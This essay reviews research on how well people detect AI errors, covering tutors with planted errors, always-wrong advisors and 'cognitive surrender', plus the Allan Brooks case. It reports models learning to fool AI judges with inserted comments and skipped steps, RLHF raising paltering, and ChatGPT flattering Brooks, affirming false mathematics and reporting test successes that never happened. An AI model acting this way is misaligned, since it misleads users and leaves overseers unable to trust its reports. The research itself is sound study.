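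The experiment supports the assumption that selection depends on a judge's limits. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the model learned to exploit it sooner. This also happened sooner when the judge compared two solutions, as human raters often do.

The inserted comments are good evidence of learned persuasion, since selecting among ordinary mathematical mistakes would not produce them in nearly every solution. But they worked on an AI judge, and a person would probably be suspicious of a comment in a solution saying that it had been accepted. Skipped steps are more likely to mislead people. Participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues flagged only 39% of omissions.

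Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to criticize solutions as well as write them, and showing the criticism to the judge. Accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed near its peak. Without a strict word limit, the critic learned to win with long objections, even when the solution was correct.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are technically true). Approval and misleading language can therefore increase together, though the experiment measured satisfaction rather than people's ability to find errors.

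In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how persuasive the models were. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Some of the models had been trained specifically to persuade, so the study doesn't show that ordinary training on human approval has this effect.

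Reports from daily use fit the selection argument but are weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Raters would find work on these tasks the hardest to check, so training would be least likely to remove these faults there. But models make more mistakes on hard tasks however developers train them, so the same pattern could appear without selection for convincing errors.

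## Learners using a statistics tutor with planted errors

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment only had to judge whether answers were correct. People who use a chatbot to learn have a different goal, and they often know too little about the subject to judge its replies. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 177 learners a statistics tutor with planted errors. The learners reported an error only about 15% of the time, and those who encountered errors did much worse on the practice problems.

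### The tutor and the report button

The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in a learning environment like Coursera, a website for online courses. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were learning, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from the institute where Li teaches. The participants were college students and adult learners, who worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help whenever they liked.

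The learners could also check the tutor's replies using an online textbook and search engines. The researchers asked them to report any problem they noticed, put a button for this under every reply and offered a small bonus. Most chatbot users earn nothing for finding a mistake, so they probably report even fewer errors.

Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, while those who encountered none got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that researchers didn't assign learners to groups purely at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues used Bayesian causal inference, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of the errors themselves. A gap of at least 30 points would be hard to explain only by other differences between the groups.

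Some learners seem to have avoided an error without reporting it. Learners reported about 15% of errors, but those who met errors still solved at least 25% of problems correctly. Even if every report led to a correct answer, at least ten correct answers in every hundred must have come from learners who reported nothing. They may have noticed the error without pressing the button, ignored the reply or guessed. This calculation is rough because the first figure is a percentage of errors and the second is a percentage of problems.

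Students don't always treat a mistake as worth reporting. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, participants who noticed a tutor's mistake usually explained it away or played it down. An AI tutor accepted one student's answer that a program copies a list and drops everything except text, when it drops only the text. The student realized the mistake after seeing the model answers, but called it "expected". A report button therefore probably records fewer errors than people notice.

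Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability (self-efficacy). Someone who follows a wrong explanation and then struggles with the problem may conclude that they are bad at statistics, since they have no reason to suspect the tutor.

### Checking only when something seems wrong

Many participants decided whether to check a reply by comparing it with what they already knew. If they saw no conflict, they felt no need to look further, as Li explains in the Stevens article. The table shows how this rule works for learners with different beliefs.

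| What the learner believes | Tutor's reply is correct | Tutor's reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | No conflict | Conflict, so the learner checks |
| Nothing yet | No conflict | No conflict |
| The same mistake as the tutor | Conflict, so the learner checks | No conflict |

Learners can use the rule to catch the error only if they already know the answer, in which case they have little need for a tutor. A learner who shares the tutor's mistake will doubt the correct reply and accept the wrong one. In the budget conversation, someone who adds percentages would have questioned the correct figure of 48,000.

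*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes two real chats in which students successfully questioned ChatGPT's errors. In one, ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and the student asked whether it should be 12.167. In the other, ChatGPT overlooked that the two sets in the student's question both contained the number 6, and the student asked whether the overlap affected the answer. ChatGPT conceded at once in both cases, so the correction was easy once the student had a specific doubt.

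The student with the scores already had the right number. The student with the sets may not have known the answer, but saw that the reply did not account for part of the question. A beginner can sometimes do this too, by checking whether the reply used each piece of information in the question, but they need to know enough to tell which pieces matter.

Natural errors can also be more common in feedback to students who know less. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam and found errors in 167 of them, or 7%. Of these, 137 were responses to wrong answers. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on correct ones. One likely reason is that confirming a correct answer takes less explanation than diagnosing a wrong one. Students were therefore about four times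 as likely to get feedback with an error when they had just shown that they didn't know the answer and most needed good feedback.

Yazan and colleagues found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people who rated themselves as more familiar with the topic were less likely to reach the right answer. They suspect that participants judged their own familiarity poorly. A learner who recognizes all the terms in a reply may think they have checked that it is correct.

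### Trust and the wish to finish

Some of Li and colleagues' participants accepted replies without checking because they felt the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li thinks eloquent, confident wording makes a chatbot seem competent. Participants who trusted the chatbot less more often reported its errors correctly.

Yazan and colleagues found that trust made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong but more accurate when it was right, so lower trust also has a drawback. A learner who rejected everything the tutor said would avoid its errors but learn nothing from it. Ideally, learners would judge how much to trust each reply, but this is difficult when wrong replies sound the same as correct ones.

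A later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), gives two further reasons from earlier work. Learners have more to take in than they can handle (cognitive overload), and they put short-term gains first. For someone working through exercises, the short-term gain is finishing the current one. Checking the reply in the textbook delays that, and brings no immediate benefit if the reply is correct. The benefit of checking comes later, for instance in an exam.

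### Who was affected most

Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in accuracy on the practice problems when they encountered errors.

The first comparison concerns detection and the second concerns harm, and groups that differ in one may not differ in the other. A learner who knows some statistics can work out the answer despite a bad reply, whether or not they report it, while a beginner depends on the reply. Non-native speakers may have less attention left for checking because reading takes them more effort, but this is a guess. The comparison doesn't explain why women's accuracy fell further than men's.

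Li suggests that teachers might keep chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce them once students know the basics and are preparing for a test. The suggestion follows from the findings about prior knowledge, but the study did not compare early use with late use. Beginners may also have the most to gain from a tutor that answers at any hour.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tutor is wrong. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, reports a much lower error rate than the exam study. Human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, an AI model for teaching, and flagged factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 drafts. In one of the five, LearnLM gave the wrong number in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the count includes only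 errors that the tutors noticed. A tutor that mostly asks questions also makes fewer factual claims than one that explains.

With a tutor that makes about one error in 700 messages, a student who never checked anything would seldom be harmed, but would also get almost no practice at doubting the tutor. Li and colleagues' results show how learners handle the errors they meet, but give little evidence of how often learners would meet one with a current tutor.

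### Shorter replies and constant uncertainty

In the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues tested two modified versions of the chatbot in another quasi-experiment. One gave shorter replies and the other always expressed uncertainty.

Shorter replies helped learners detect logical fallacies, where a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given for it. Shorter replies didn't lead learners to use other resources more. This suggests that learners read the replies more closely but were no more inclined to check them elsewhere. A short reply puts a conclusion near its reasons, which makes a mismatch easier to see. It doesn't help with a wrong formula or definition, because a learner can only detect that by knowing the right one or looking it up.

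Shortening a reply can also remove steps the reader needs. Park and colleagues found that readers often overlook a missing step, so a tutor that skips steps to save words could make some errors harder to notice. A tutor can shorten its replies more safely by cutting repetition and side remarks and keeping every step of the reasoning.

The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong replies, but had mixed effects on learning. In Park and colleagues' experiment, hedged wording barely changed how often people flagged errors. These findings are compatible because a learner can decide not to rely on a reply without knowing what is wrong with it.

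An invented example shows why avoiding errors may not improve learning. Suppose 80 of a tutor's 100 replies are correct, and a learner accepts 90% of replies that sound confident but only 60% of those that sound uncertain. The last row shows a tutor that expresses doubt about 10 of its correct replies and 10 of its wrong ones.

| Tutor's wording | Correct replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted |
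|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 72 | 18 |
| Always uncertain | 48 | 12 |
| Uncertain about 20 replies | 69 | 15 |

With constant uncertainty, the learner avoids 6 wrong replies but also loses 24 correct ones. With selective uncertainty, the learner avoids 3 wrong replies and loses only 3 correct ones, because the uncertainty is more common among the wrong replies. Selective uncertainty also helps the learner decide which replies to check.

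Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot. These learners may learn more than before if they turn to the textbook, but they learn less if they simply move on.

Tying the doubt to the model's own confidence can make it more credible. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), researchers had a model answer 40 questions with wording that matched its internal confidence, such as "I am not sure the answer is A" when confidence was low. Such wording can help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the model were highly confident in an error, it would still state the error confidently, and the learner might be even more inclined to believe it.

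### A class that searched for ChatGPT's errors

Li and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves whether a reply was suspicious. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe a class of 30 power-engineering students at Georgia Tech who didn't have to. Their exam assessment included a wrong solution by ChatGPT o1, and the instructors asked them to identify, explain and correct its errors.

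The problem concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth in a circuit without doing useful work. The load's demand for it varies between −36 and 60 in suitable units. The designer can offset this demand with an inductor that is always connected and a capacitor on a switch. Each switch position cancels the demand at one level, and the designer chooses the two levels to minimize the largest remaining mismatch.

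This is like placing two bus stops on a 96-meter road to make the longest walk as short as possible. ChatGPT put them at the two ends, so someone in the middle has to walk 48 meters. The best places are a quarter and three quarters of the way along, which cuts the longest walk to 24 meters. In the circuit, these points correspond to −12 and 36. Using them raises the lowest power factor, a measure of how efficiently the circuit draws power, from about 0.72 to 0.90.

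ChatGPT made two more errors in the solution. It wrote that the mismatch could reach 60 or 96, although its own switching rule limits it to 48. It also claimed that nobody could do better with "a single fixed capacitor", although the capacitor in the problem is on a switch. Most of its other arithmetic was correct, so a student who rechecked only the calculations would have found little wrong with the design.

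Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of 90, or 56%. This is far above the 15% in the statistics study, but the subject, the students and the errors all differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of telling people to search.

The instruction removes some obstacles to noticing errors. The students knew that the solution was wrong, so they had reason to check it even if nothing looked suspicious. Looking for errors was the exercise, so it didn't compete with another task, and finding them earned marks. An ordinary user knows that chatbots make mistakes but seldom knows that a particular reply contains one.

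The instruction doesn't supply the missing knowledge. One student reported solving the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, getting the same wrong answer, and then not knowing what to do. Solving a problem independently is usually a good way to check a reply, but here it seemed to confirm the wrong answer. Talkington and Molzahn had written the problem, so ChatGPT could not have copied the mistake from earlier students' solutions to it. Cancelling the demand at both extremes is probably just an easy mistake for both people and models to make.

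A student who knows that errors exist still doesn't know which steps are correct. Someone determined to find a mistake may flag a correct step, as the AI checker in Park and colleagues' study often did when it searched for missing premises. The class results don't include how often students flagged correct steps.

Finding errors and fixing them were also partly separate skills. Eleven students found every error, but only eight corrected everything. Seven identified no errors, but only two corrected nothing, so at least five students improved part of the solution without identifying any errors in it. They may have solved the problem afresh, and got some of it right, without comparing their work closely with ChatGPT's.

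In 2023, the instructors gave 28 students in an earlier class a GPT-4 solution to a similar problem, with nearly a dozen errors. These were easier to find because many were obvious, and 21 students found all or nearly all of them. In one, GPT-4 gave 4,167 ohms where its own formula gives about 4.2. Anyone who recalculated that line would have seen the error, even without knowing how to design the circuit.

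The two classes had different students and slightly different problems, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit the idea that as models improve, the remaining errors take more understanding to find. OpenAI's next model, o3, came out at the end of the 2025 course and got both circuit problems essentially right. It still struggled to write the equations for power flow in a network, a problem the instructors had also set in 2023.

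## People advised repeatedly by an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who can't judge a single reply can still learn from experience how far to trust an assistant. The advisor in the study could be wrong in every conversation. People came to trust it less only when the researchers showed them the correct answer after each conversation. Without the correct answers, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

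### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. The questions were hard, and students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

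Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", usually a language model, and answered each one again. The instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong. In the first experiment, the conversations averaged just over a minute.

The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. The helpful advisor argued for the correct answer in all four, the mixed advisor in two, and the unhelpful advisor in none. In the fifth, all three types of advisor argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

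Each of the four experiments changed part of this design:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. This is ground-truth feedback, because it comes from a source other than the model. The fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about.
- Experiment 2 was the same, with 128 new students, but without feedback.
- Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. Some had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint giving the advisor's answer. The fifth question was the one they had most confidently got right, so the advisor had to talk them out of a correct answer.
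- Experiment 4 compared a model with human advisors, who were other participants. The people they advised were 263 adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback.

### With and without the correct answers

The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Advice | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
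| 1 | Conversation with model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Conversation with model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Conversation with model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Conversation with model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Conversation with model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Conversation with person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

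The paper's abstract gives 67% and 21% with feedback, and 38% and 48% without it. These figures all come from the roughly 200 students who had conversations in Experiment 3, although the abstract presents them as results across four experiments. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), so there is no good evidence that the unhelpful advisor was more persuasive.

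The rates in Experiments 1 and 2 are higher because participants were unsure of their original answer to the fifth question. Their average confidence in it was just over 20%, compared with 95% in Experiment 3.

In Experiment 1, the unhelpful advisor still persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question, after feedback had shown it to be wrong on the first four. Some of these students might have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a random switch as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence in the original answer, so it ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. The estimate averages 40% for the fifth question, which puts the advisor's success about 21 percentage points above chance. Yet these students rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

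### What participants could learn without feedback

The researchers' choice of questions made feedback especially important. Of the first four, the participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly.

| Participant's original answer | Helpful advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two questions) | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Wrong (two questions) | Disagrees | Agrees |

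Each advisor agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. A participant who felt sure of all four answers could tell the advisors apart only by the quality of their arguments.

Outside the experiment, users can learn more from an advisor's agreement. Suppose a user has probability *q* of being right on questions with two possible answers. An advisor that is always right agrees with the user with probability *q*, and one that is always wrong agrees with probability 1 − *q*. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the advisor is always right rather than always wrong by *q*/(1 − *q*). This factor is 9 for a user who is right 90% of the time, but 1 for a user who is guessing, who therefore learns nothing from agreement.

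Participants were closer to guessing than they realized. Only 55% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct, so right answers outnumbered wrong ones by a factor of about 1.2. On questions this hard, they would have learned little about the advisor by comparing its answers with their own, even if the researchers had not balanced how often the two agreed. People can test an assistant better by asking it about a subject they know well, though the result may not carry over to other subjects.

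Participants did respond to the quality of the arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when participants who got no feedback disagreed with the model, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting its false claims didn't make them more skeptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

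Even people who get feedback may not learn about every error. One question in Experiment 4 was whether the Earth would be smoother or rougher than a billiard ball if both were the same size. GPT-5 argued for the correct answer, rougher, but gave the height of Mount Everest on a ball 57 mm wide as about 0.15 mm, when it would be about 0.04 mm. A participant who then saw that "rougher" was correct had a reason to trust the advisor more, despite the error in its argument.

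Everyday feedback is rarely so prompt or clear. The results of career or diet advice may take months to appear and depend on many other things, and some questions about history or personal conflicts never get a definite answer.

### Trust that starts high

In the first conversation of Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues had instead expected participants to distrust the advisor at first and rely on it more as it proved accurate. In Experiment 2, without feedback, the persuasion rate showed no clear change from one conversation to the next.

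In Experiment 1, when participants received feedback, the share of disagreements won by the helpful advisor rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. Over the same period, the share fell from 77% to 54% for the mixed advisor and from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful one. The unhelpful advisor's share rose to 61% in the fifth conversation, probably because participants were much less sure about the question in that conversation.

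Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models is "lost rather than gained", which is a little too strong. In their planned test in Experiment 4, they found no significant rise after a good record, but that test compared first conversations in which the advisor was mostly right with final ones in which it was right about half the time. They later added a fairer comparison, in which GPT-5's success rose from 74% to 90%. The evidence for this rise is weak, and it weakened further when they used a larger set of first conversations as the baseline.

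People may have brought trust from earlier experiences with chatbots into the first conversation, so the high starting point need not mean that they trust a stranger blindly. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 in Experiment 4 (94%) correctly judged that the advisor was an AI, and many had presumably used chatbots before.

### Hints and human advisors

Experiment 3 included hints to test whether an advisor needs conversation to build trust. Conversations were more persuasive overall, succeeding 42% of the time, compared with 17% for hints. But with feedback, a good record helped in both cases, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much. People seem to have simply learned whether the advisor's answers were likely to be right, much as they might learn whether to believe a weather forecast. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate extra effect of conversation.

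Human advisors gained little from a good record, perhaps because many explained correct answers badly. When assigned a true position, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One person supported a true claim by saying that Everest isn't even a mile tall. Feedback could confirm that such an advisor was right, but their explanation gave people little reason to rely on them next time.

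### When true claims had an advantage

If true claims were always easier to defend, people could resist a bad advisor without knowing its record. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments on 677 disagreements in which the model's record didn't determine whether it was right. The model won 81% of the disagreements in which it argued for the true answer and 71% of those in which it argued for the false one.

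The advantage depended on how confident the participant was.

| Confidence in original answer | Model argues for true answer | Model argues for false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

According to these estimates from a statistical model, confidence mainly protected people who were right to begin with. When people were unsure, the false answer was about as easy to defend as the true one. People often ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, so they may get little of this protection.

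One-line hints gave true answers no advantage, which suggests that people need to see an argument to find its weaknesses. The model also had trouble defending some false positions. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, gave in 54% of the time when it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. Excluding all conversations in which a model gave in reduced the overall advantage from 10 points to 8, which is borderline evidence (p = 0.053).

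Participants who said they had studied a subject were no better at resisting the model's arguments about it. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted more. People were more likely to switch when the model's first message flattered them, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the switching.

### A model with orders to persuade

The researchers told the model to persuade participants to choose its assigned answer and never to change position, and they allowed it to lie. Ordinary chatbots usually make mistakes by accident and may drop them when challenged, as ChatGPT did with the two students who questioned its statistics. A chatbot that was wrong by accident would probably persuade fewer people.

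This objection applies less to the finding about feedback. Without feedback, people followed helpful and unhelpful hints at similar rates, 19% and 16%, though a hint contains no argument.

All the evidence about what happens without feedback comes from undergraduates at one American university. Jones and colleagues did not pay the students for correct answers, so the students had little reason to think hard. But the researchers also mentioned deception in the consent form and told the students to think critically, which probably made them more cautious than most users. Five short conversations in one session are also a poor substitute for months of using the same chatbot.

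### An AI that is wrong half the time

An advisor that is always wrong is an extreme case. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied one that was right about half the time. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, like the sourdough question. Most participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

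In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Including the puzzles on which they didn't consult it, they got 71.0% right when the chatbot had the correct answer and 31.5% right when it had the wrong one. A group without the chatbot got 45.8% right.

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Among people with access, confidence didn't fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

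Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the result. Their wider theory treats AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this theory faces significant challenges as currently framed.

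The 79.8% also overstates how often the chatbot caused a wrong answer, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer on their own. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people saw it on only 52.8% of them. If it affected only the puzzles on which people asked for it, it reduced correct answers by about 27 per hundred consultations (14.3 / 0.528). On that assumption, people would have been wrong anyway about two thirds of the times they followed the wrong advice.

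People can adopt a wrong answer even after checking it, so following one doesn't prove that they didn't think. Adoption is only an indirect measure of failing to detect an error.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants overruled wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also followed correct advice more often (92.2% versus 87.6%).

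General distrust would have made people reject more of the right advice as well as the wrong, so they must have become better at telling the two apart. The chatbot was right or wrong at random from puzzle to puzzle, so its record could not help them do this. They probably checked its answers more carefully. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong advice they saw.

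### Confidence in wrong answers

The participants in these studies were expected to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) also let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

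In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult one. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen unrequested, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

In the experiments without payment for accuracy, people with AI advice got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The advice must therefore have led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have gotten right.

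In one experiment, with 812 participants, the researchers measured confidence. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People may report low confidence when they decline to answer, but this could explain only a small part of the gap. People without AI declined 17% of the questions in this experiment. Even if they rated their confidence as zero each time, their average for the remaining questions would be only about 36.

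Other participants in the same experiment gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, answering earns money on average only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI advice got 17% right and declined 2%, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average. Those without AI lost about 1 cent. Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

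### When deferring makes sense

It can be a good policy to follow advice without checking it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* draws on an account by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski.

In the account described in the 2026 paper, people may treat a source as an authority on a question if they can rationally judge that it will reach a more accurate conclusion than they would alone. Suppose an assistant is right with probability *a*, a user working alone is right with probability *h*, and the user can't tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong. Following every answer gives an accuracy of *a* and ignoring them all gives *h*, so the user should follow them all if *a* is greater than *h*.

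Shaw and Nave agree, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot answered correctly 71.0% of the time when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%. People without it answered correctly 45.8% of the time. People were therefore about 5 points more accurate overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

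Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and anyone used to stronger models could reasonably have expected good advice, since such models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the film questions correctly. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

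The argument also explains much of what Jones and colleagues found. A person who gets no feedback has little reason to change their opinion of an advisor. Even after four known errors, it can make sense to keep following an advisor with a good reputation. Suppose a person's trust is equivalent to having seen a chatbot answer 18 of 20 questions correctly. Four errors bring the record to 18 of 24, or 75%, which is still better than guessing. If their trust is equivalent to having seen only four answers, all correct, the same errors bring the record to 4 of 8, or 50%.

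This defense works only if the earlier experience involved similar questions. A chatbot that is right about everyday matters may be wrong about nearly every obscure film detail, and users can't discover this without some correct answers to check it against. The defense also doesn't justify an average confidence of 76 out of 100 in answers that are right about a tenth of the time.

People can also defer too little. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes research in which 89 participants worked with seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. The participants adapted to the advisers but made less use of the advice than they could have.

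## Allan Brooks's three-week conversation about false mathematics

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people kept trusting an advisor that was always wrong unless someone showed them the correct answers. Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, went nearly three weeks without such feedback in May 2025. During a long conversation, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption used by banks and governments. He had doubts and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real.

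Brooks later gave the transcript to The New York Times, whose reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the events. DT Next reprinted their report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes a separate analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. The conversation took about 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

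### From pi to broken encryption

On May 6, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, found the tone at first "pretty straightforward and accurate". The tone changed when Brooks said that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful.

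*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives more of that reply, in which ChatGPT agreed with the remark and added that mathematics tends to work in two dimensions. This is false, since mathematicians work in any number of dimensions and the theory of relativity uses four. A correction at this point might have ended the matter.

Brooks then wondered whether numbers themselves could change over time. ChatGPT treated the idea as a breakthrough and named it Chronoarithmics. But mathematics already has a standard way to describe change, which is a function of time. Such a function can record that a share price is 5 today and 6 tomorrow without the number 5 itself changing. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the Times consulted, said the work blurred precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words, but someone who doesn't know the precise meanings can't see the blurring.

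Each later claim treated the earlier ones as established.

| ChatGPT's claim | What it relied on | What took the place of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that change over time are a new theory | Mathematics is stuck in two dimensions | Praise, a name and mathematical symbols |
| The theory helps with hard practical problems | The theory makes sense | Programs that Brooks could not read |
| The theory breaks modern encryption | The theory solves hard problems | Reports of successful simulations |
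| A security agency is probably watching Brooks | He can break encryption | The silence of the people he had warned |

The first practical problem was the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the items with the greatest total value within a weight limit. ChatGPT proposed letting the values and weights change over time. That is a different problem, so solving it would not be progress on the original. Brooks had no training in computer science, and ChatGPT told him he needed none. His laptop ran the programs for hours, and by the evening of May 8 ChatGPT was telling him he had something worth patenting.

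When Brooks and ChatGPT moved on to encryption, ChatGPT first wrote real programs, which made little progress, and then reported successes that had not happened. Tao told the Times that language models often cheat when users ask them for code to verify something. Cheating is easy here because a program can print that it has found a secret key without looking for one.

An outsider can test a codebreaking method without understanding its theory by encrypting a message, keeping the key secret and seeing whether the codebreaker can read it. According to Milton, one cryptography expert sent Brooks puzzles to solve but then stopped replying. ChatGPT both wrote the other tests and reported their results.

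On May 15, Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, using documents that ChatGPT had prepared. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that people were silent because the findings were so serious. But one would expect silence if experts saw nothing in the claims, so it should have lowered Brooks's confidence. A reply would presumably have counted as support too, so neither outcome could count against the theory.

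### Fifty questions to the same conversation

Brooks asked good questions. On May 13, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a "role-playing loop" and whether the theory existed only within their conversation. ChatGPT replied that it was not role-playing and that he was not hallucinating.

Each such request came at the end of the same conversation, so the model answered by continuing a text in which its own earlier replies had called the theory revolutionary and reported successful tests. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who add to a scene rather than break it off. She told the Times that advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend would have been a poor next line at that point in the story. Training that rewards agreement probably also pushed the model to keep endorsing the theory.

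If each of the 50 requests had had an independent 10% chance of producing an honest answer, all 50 would have failed in only about one conversation in 200 (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The replies were therefore probably strongly correlated.

To measure how much ChatGPT agreed with Brooks, Adler used classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had helped develop. Zeff reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Judging how unusual this was would require the same figures for ordinary conversations.

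Brooks brought other people's doubts into the same conversation. His older brother told him to snap out of it, and Brooks passed this on to ChatGPT. According to Milton, ChatGPT answered with a long message that included a section on why his brother was wrong.

Opening a new chat might not have helped either, because in early 2025 OpenAI had introduced a memory feature that lets ChatGPT recall details from previous chats. The feature is on by default, and Toner points out that with it on, a fresh chat is "actually not fresh". Someone who opens a new chat to escape an old mistake should therefore turn memory off first.

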